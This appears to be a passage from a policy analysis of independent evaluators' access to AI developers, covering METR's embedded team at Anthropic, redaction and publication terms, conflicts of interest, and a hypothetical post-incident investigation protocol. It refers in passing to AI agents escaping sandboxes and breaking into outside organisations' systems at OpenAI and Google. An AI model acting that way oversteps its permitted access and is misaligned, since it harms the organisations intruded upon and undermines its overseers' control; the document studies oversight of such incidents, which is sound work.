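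Anthropic keeps approval rights over what new evaluators publish, on the grounds that they are still learning how its models work and establishing a working relationship. Stein and colleagues recommended similar stages for access, but publication is different because a team can show that it keeps secrets without giving the host control over its conclusions. Anthropic could protect its secrets in the first tier with the same redaction rules it uses in the second.

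The approval rule also gives a new team a reason to be lenient. A first-tier team that finds a serious flaw and insists on publishing it may lose both the report and its chance of promotion to the second tier. At a minimum, a first-tier contract should let the team disclose that it did a review, how much time and access it had, and whether the company refused to approve its report.

### What METR's team can and cannot see

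Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. People who work in the office every day can hear in conversation about documents that a visiting team might not know to ask for.

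Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain closed. These exclusions are easy to justify, but each could hide something relevant. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how people misuse Claude. If Anthropic's lawyers led an incident investigation, much of the evidence might become privileged. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a model's chain of thought would want to know whether the architecture lets the model do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

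Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share these details after an internal review if the risk justifies it. This exception is sensible, but Anthropic still decides when METR needs the information.

Press accounts differ on how these categories work. Reuters and Clubic describe them as things METR can't see, while UA.News lists the same three as grounds for removing material from METR's reports. METR can tell the public that a cut was excessive only if it has read the passage Anthropic removed. A contract should therefore list separately what the team may not read and what it may not publish, and the team should make both lists public.

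The embedded team's work is also closed to other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means most of METR's experts can't check the team's reasoning before publication.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article published by The Indian Express, reports that developers have discussed stricter measures. One would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, METR would need 24 people, about half its staff, to place six at each of four companies. Another would have company employees observe the evaluators at work. That could undermine private interviews, and it would let the company see how the team designs its tests, which the EU Code and Brundage and colleagues both try to prevent.

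### Control over publication

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Amodei had promised the opposite three weeks earlier. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, one person said.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told previous evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

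Outsiders can't determine exactly what the companies demanded, because the sources were anonymous and the negotiations private. But the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Anthropic's denial covers evaluators it already knew, and the company openly keeps the right to approve new ones. Reuters also saw a contract with language that AI companies already use for some evaluators. This language can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" as anything the team learns on the premises, the company can veto nearly the whole report, whatever its executives have said about editorial independence.

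METR's terms at Anthropic are much better. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. In 2025, METR had only an informal understanding to protect its conclusions.

In a separate investigation, METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact parts of the report. Anthropic appears to have done so liberally, according to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. METR still published that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. It also described three unreleased models, using codenames that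 Anthropic supplied in place of its internal ones, so that readers could compare the models without Anthropic identifying them. Anthropic had no duty to share its data and gave METR more than the original scope required, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

Readers need to know whether the redacted text matters. At the top of its report on four companies, METR confirms in a "redaction summary statement" that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report indicates otherwise. A clause requiring such a statement would be good in any contract, since it doesn't harm a host whose redactions are reasonable. A team that couldn't honestly make the statement would have to tell readers so.

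METR also asks for timely publication, and a right to publish is much less useful without a deadline. A company could delay a report without formally vetoing it by taking months to review the draft, and it might have replaced the model by then.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Private interviews let a team compare the official account with what individual employees know. For its 11-week study, METR used interviews and informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's chat system. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Such self-reports are weak evidence of productivity, but an outside team could hardly have collected them by testing the model remotely.

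Employees will speak freely only if they know they won't lose their jobs for it. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees has made that harder to promise. Two of the three believe contact with evaluators was the reason, and OpenAI denies it. Outsiders can't tell who is right because they don't have the messages or the policies. An employee deciding whether to talk to METR faces the same uncertainty and will probably avoid the risk.

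A written list of permitted topics would remove much of this doubt if the host also promised not to punish anyone who keeps to it. If an employee mistakenly shared something outside the list, the host could ask the external team to delete it. Instructions to share information as one would with a colleague, like those at Anthropic, are generous but less precise, because an employee may not know what a colleague on another team is cleared to hear.

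The evaluators' letter also asks for protection from retaliation. For an external team, retaliation could mean that the host doesn't invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators understand their privileged access has drawbacks. A contract for several assessments, with a fixed end date, would protect a team better than one the host renews after each report.

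### Commercial and personal ties

Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. The first embedded evaluator it announced was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic and Faculty had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic make it less clear that Faculty meets the independence requirement. Besides the evaluation fees and the arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware.

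Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps to sell. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust them. Faculty could support that trust by publishing the value of its parent company's contracts with Anthropic and keeping its evaluators' pay and promotion separate from those contracts.

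METR refuses payment but has other ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

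METR's critical review of Anthropic in May partly addresses the concern about personal ties, but such ties could still affect smaller judgements, such as which redactions to challenge. An embedded team could reduce this risk by excluding anyone with a close relationship to someone at the host company and having colleagues without such ties review its decisions about redactions.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This problem is harder to fix. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners get their powers from the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Some critics conclude that only government regulation would work.

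### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access gives the team as much material as employees produce. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results, while also trying to design its own evaluations. He has seen security auditors make real findings in the areas they had time to reach and miss the rest. He would treat the team's findings as those of a pilot, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

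Six people working 230 days a year have 1,380 person-days, more than 75 times as many as METR and Redwood had during their six days at OpenAI. They also don't have to read every record, because if a fault affects 1% of records, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. With access to internal systems, the six should be able to draw such samples themselves instead of relying on the host's selection.

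Sampling works much less well for rare events such as Anthropic's break-ins. To find those, the team would need automated searches, which would be subject to the errors of the AI models doing the searching. The team would also have to know what to search for. Krell is therefore right that six people can't certify the whole company, but they can check specific claims and follow up specific incidents.

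Extra staff would help only if they had the right skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reuters noted that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work in its report. If that description lists the areas the team did not examine, readers can judge how much of the company the six employees covered.

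### A worked deployment protocol

The protocol below is hypothetical. It is for a team that a host calls in after a serious incident, and it combines terms from the proposals and engagements above. The deadlines and the number of cleared staff are invented, but the computing budget comes from the investigation at OpenAI.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model escapes from its sandbox or enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. The host tells the team within two business days. The team can also invoke the clause if it learns of such an incident from someone else. |
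| Named contact | The host names a manager and a deputy, either of whom can approve requests for data within one business day. The team names a leader and a deputy. |
| Cleared staff | Six members of the team pass the host's checks in advance and renew them every year. At least three must be available at a week's notice. |
| Ready accounts | The accounts stay switched off until the trigger and expire 60 days after it. Both sides test them every three months. |
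| Computing budget | The host reserves $400,000 in credits and enough capacity to run all the transcripts through an AI model in ten minutes. Both sides get an alert if spending rises far above the expected amount. |
| Records | At the trigger, the host preserves all logs, messages and transcripts, with exact times, and an encrypted copy of every model involved. |
| Scope changes | The team can add questions in writing. The host answers within two business days, and any refusal goes into the report with its reasons. |
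| Redaction deadline | The host has five business days to request specific cuts in categories listed in the contract. After that, the team may publish. A mediator settles disputes within three more days. |
| Exit | The team returns its equipment and deletes confidential material, while the host keeps a sealed copy of the evidence for a year. If either side leaves early, both may announce it. |

The trigger is an event that either side can recognise, so the host doesn't have to judge whether an incident was serious. Google had not considered its three break-ins worth disclosing publicly, but under this clause it would have had to tell the external team soon after discovering them.

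"Cleared" here means having passed the host's own checks. Tests that involve government secrets are more complicated. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that red-teamers with government security clearances may not be able to discuss their findings with a developer outside a classified setting. It also warned that a model's answers could contain legally controlled information, and asked for this kind of testing to be given legal protection, which a private protocol can't grant.

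The two sides also have to agree on equipment. METR already requires FIDO2 logins, which use cryptographic keys instead of passwords that an attacker could steal. The host could accept METR's approved devices or issue its own laptops, as Anthropic does. If the host waits until after an incident to decide, the team may spend its first day waiting for a computer.

The computing budget must allow a rate of Nt/T, where N is the number of transcripts, t is their average length in tokens, and T is the time one pass should take. For 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each (the average assumed earlier) and a ten-minute pass, the required limit is 390 million tokens a minute, close to the 400 million that OpenAI eventually allowed.

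The early-exit clause would prevent companies from withdrawing without public disclosure, which METR allowed in its four-company exercise. Companies that refuse to sign the clause might accept an anonymous count of withdrawals instead.

Keeping this protocol ready would take up the host's staff time even in a year without incidents. If each quarterly test took two employees half a day, the tests would take four person-days a year, in addition to the annual checks on six people. The credits would cost little until someone used them, but the host would have to be able to free the computing capacity quickly.

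### The protocol applied to the six-day visit to OpenAI

OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, so it must have known about the incident by then. It agreed on terms with the METR and Redwood investigators on 29 July. If a contract had already been signed and had been triggered on 20 July, the investigators would have heard from OpenAI by 22 July, a week before the terms were actually agreed.

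The protocol would have saved the most time on data collection. OpenAI took at most 12 days to collect the nearly complete set of transcripts, from the team's proposal on 3 August to the start of the last visit. If OpenAI had started on 20 July and worked as quickly, it could have finished by about 1 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The team could then have studied nearly complete data on its second visit, and might not have needed a third. This estimate is optimistic, because OpenAI was still dealing with the attack in late July. The team would still have needed its sampling test to find out whether anything was missing.

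Smaller delays would have been easier to avoid:

| What slowed the team | What the protocol would have changed |
|---|---|
| The full message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit | The preserved copy would have been ready on arrival |
| Cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis | A quarterly test of the accounts should have exposed the problem |
| The limit on tokens started at a tenth of its final level | The final level would have applied from the first day |
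| The team had to estimate when actions took place | Exact times would have been available if OpenAI's systems had recorded them |

More computing power alone would have helped little. On the first visit, the team had so few transcripts that one pass through them would have taken about 21 minutes under the original computing limit, compared with 98 minutes for the full set. A host that improves its data collection without raising the limit would therefore just shift the delay from data collection to computing.

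The redaction deadline would not have sped up this report, which the team published on 26 August, three business days after sending its last draft on 21 August. The deadline is meant for less cooperative hosts. If OpenAI had taken the 30 business days that the EU Code allows before publication of independent findings on released models, the report would not have appeared until early October.

Some of the limits would have remained under the protocol. It would guarantee an encrypted copy of the model that OpenAI locked away, but someone would still have to build a sandbox strong enough to contain the model and decide whether to run it. The records clause also cannot restore anything that agents may have changed on the message board before the trigger.

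The team could have used the clause on scope changes to ask how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could have refused, and the report would have included its reasons. If OpenAI had agreed, the work would still have taken weeks or months. Even with six cleared people, the team would have depended on AI analysts to read the transcripts, as the actual team of three did.

OpenAI would still have chosen the investigators, and a protocol with one company would not address the investigators' fear of discouraging other developers. That fear might be weaker if several developers signed the same protocol before any of them had an incident, because a team that published an unwelcome report about one company would keep its contracts with the others.
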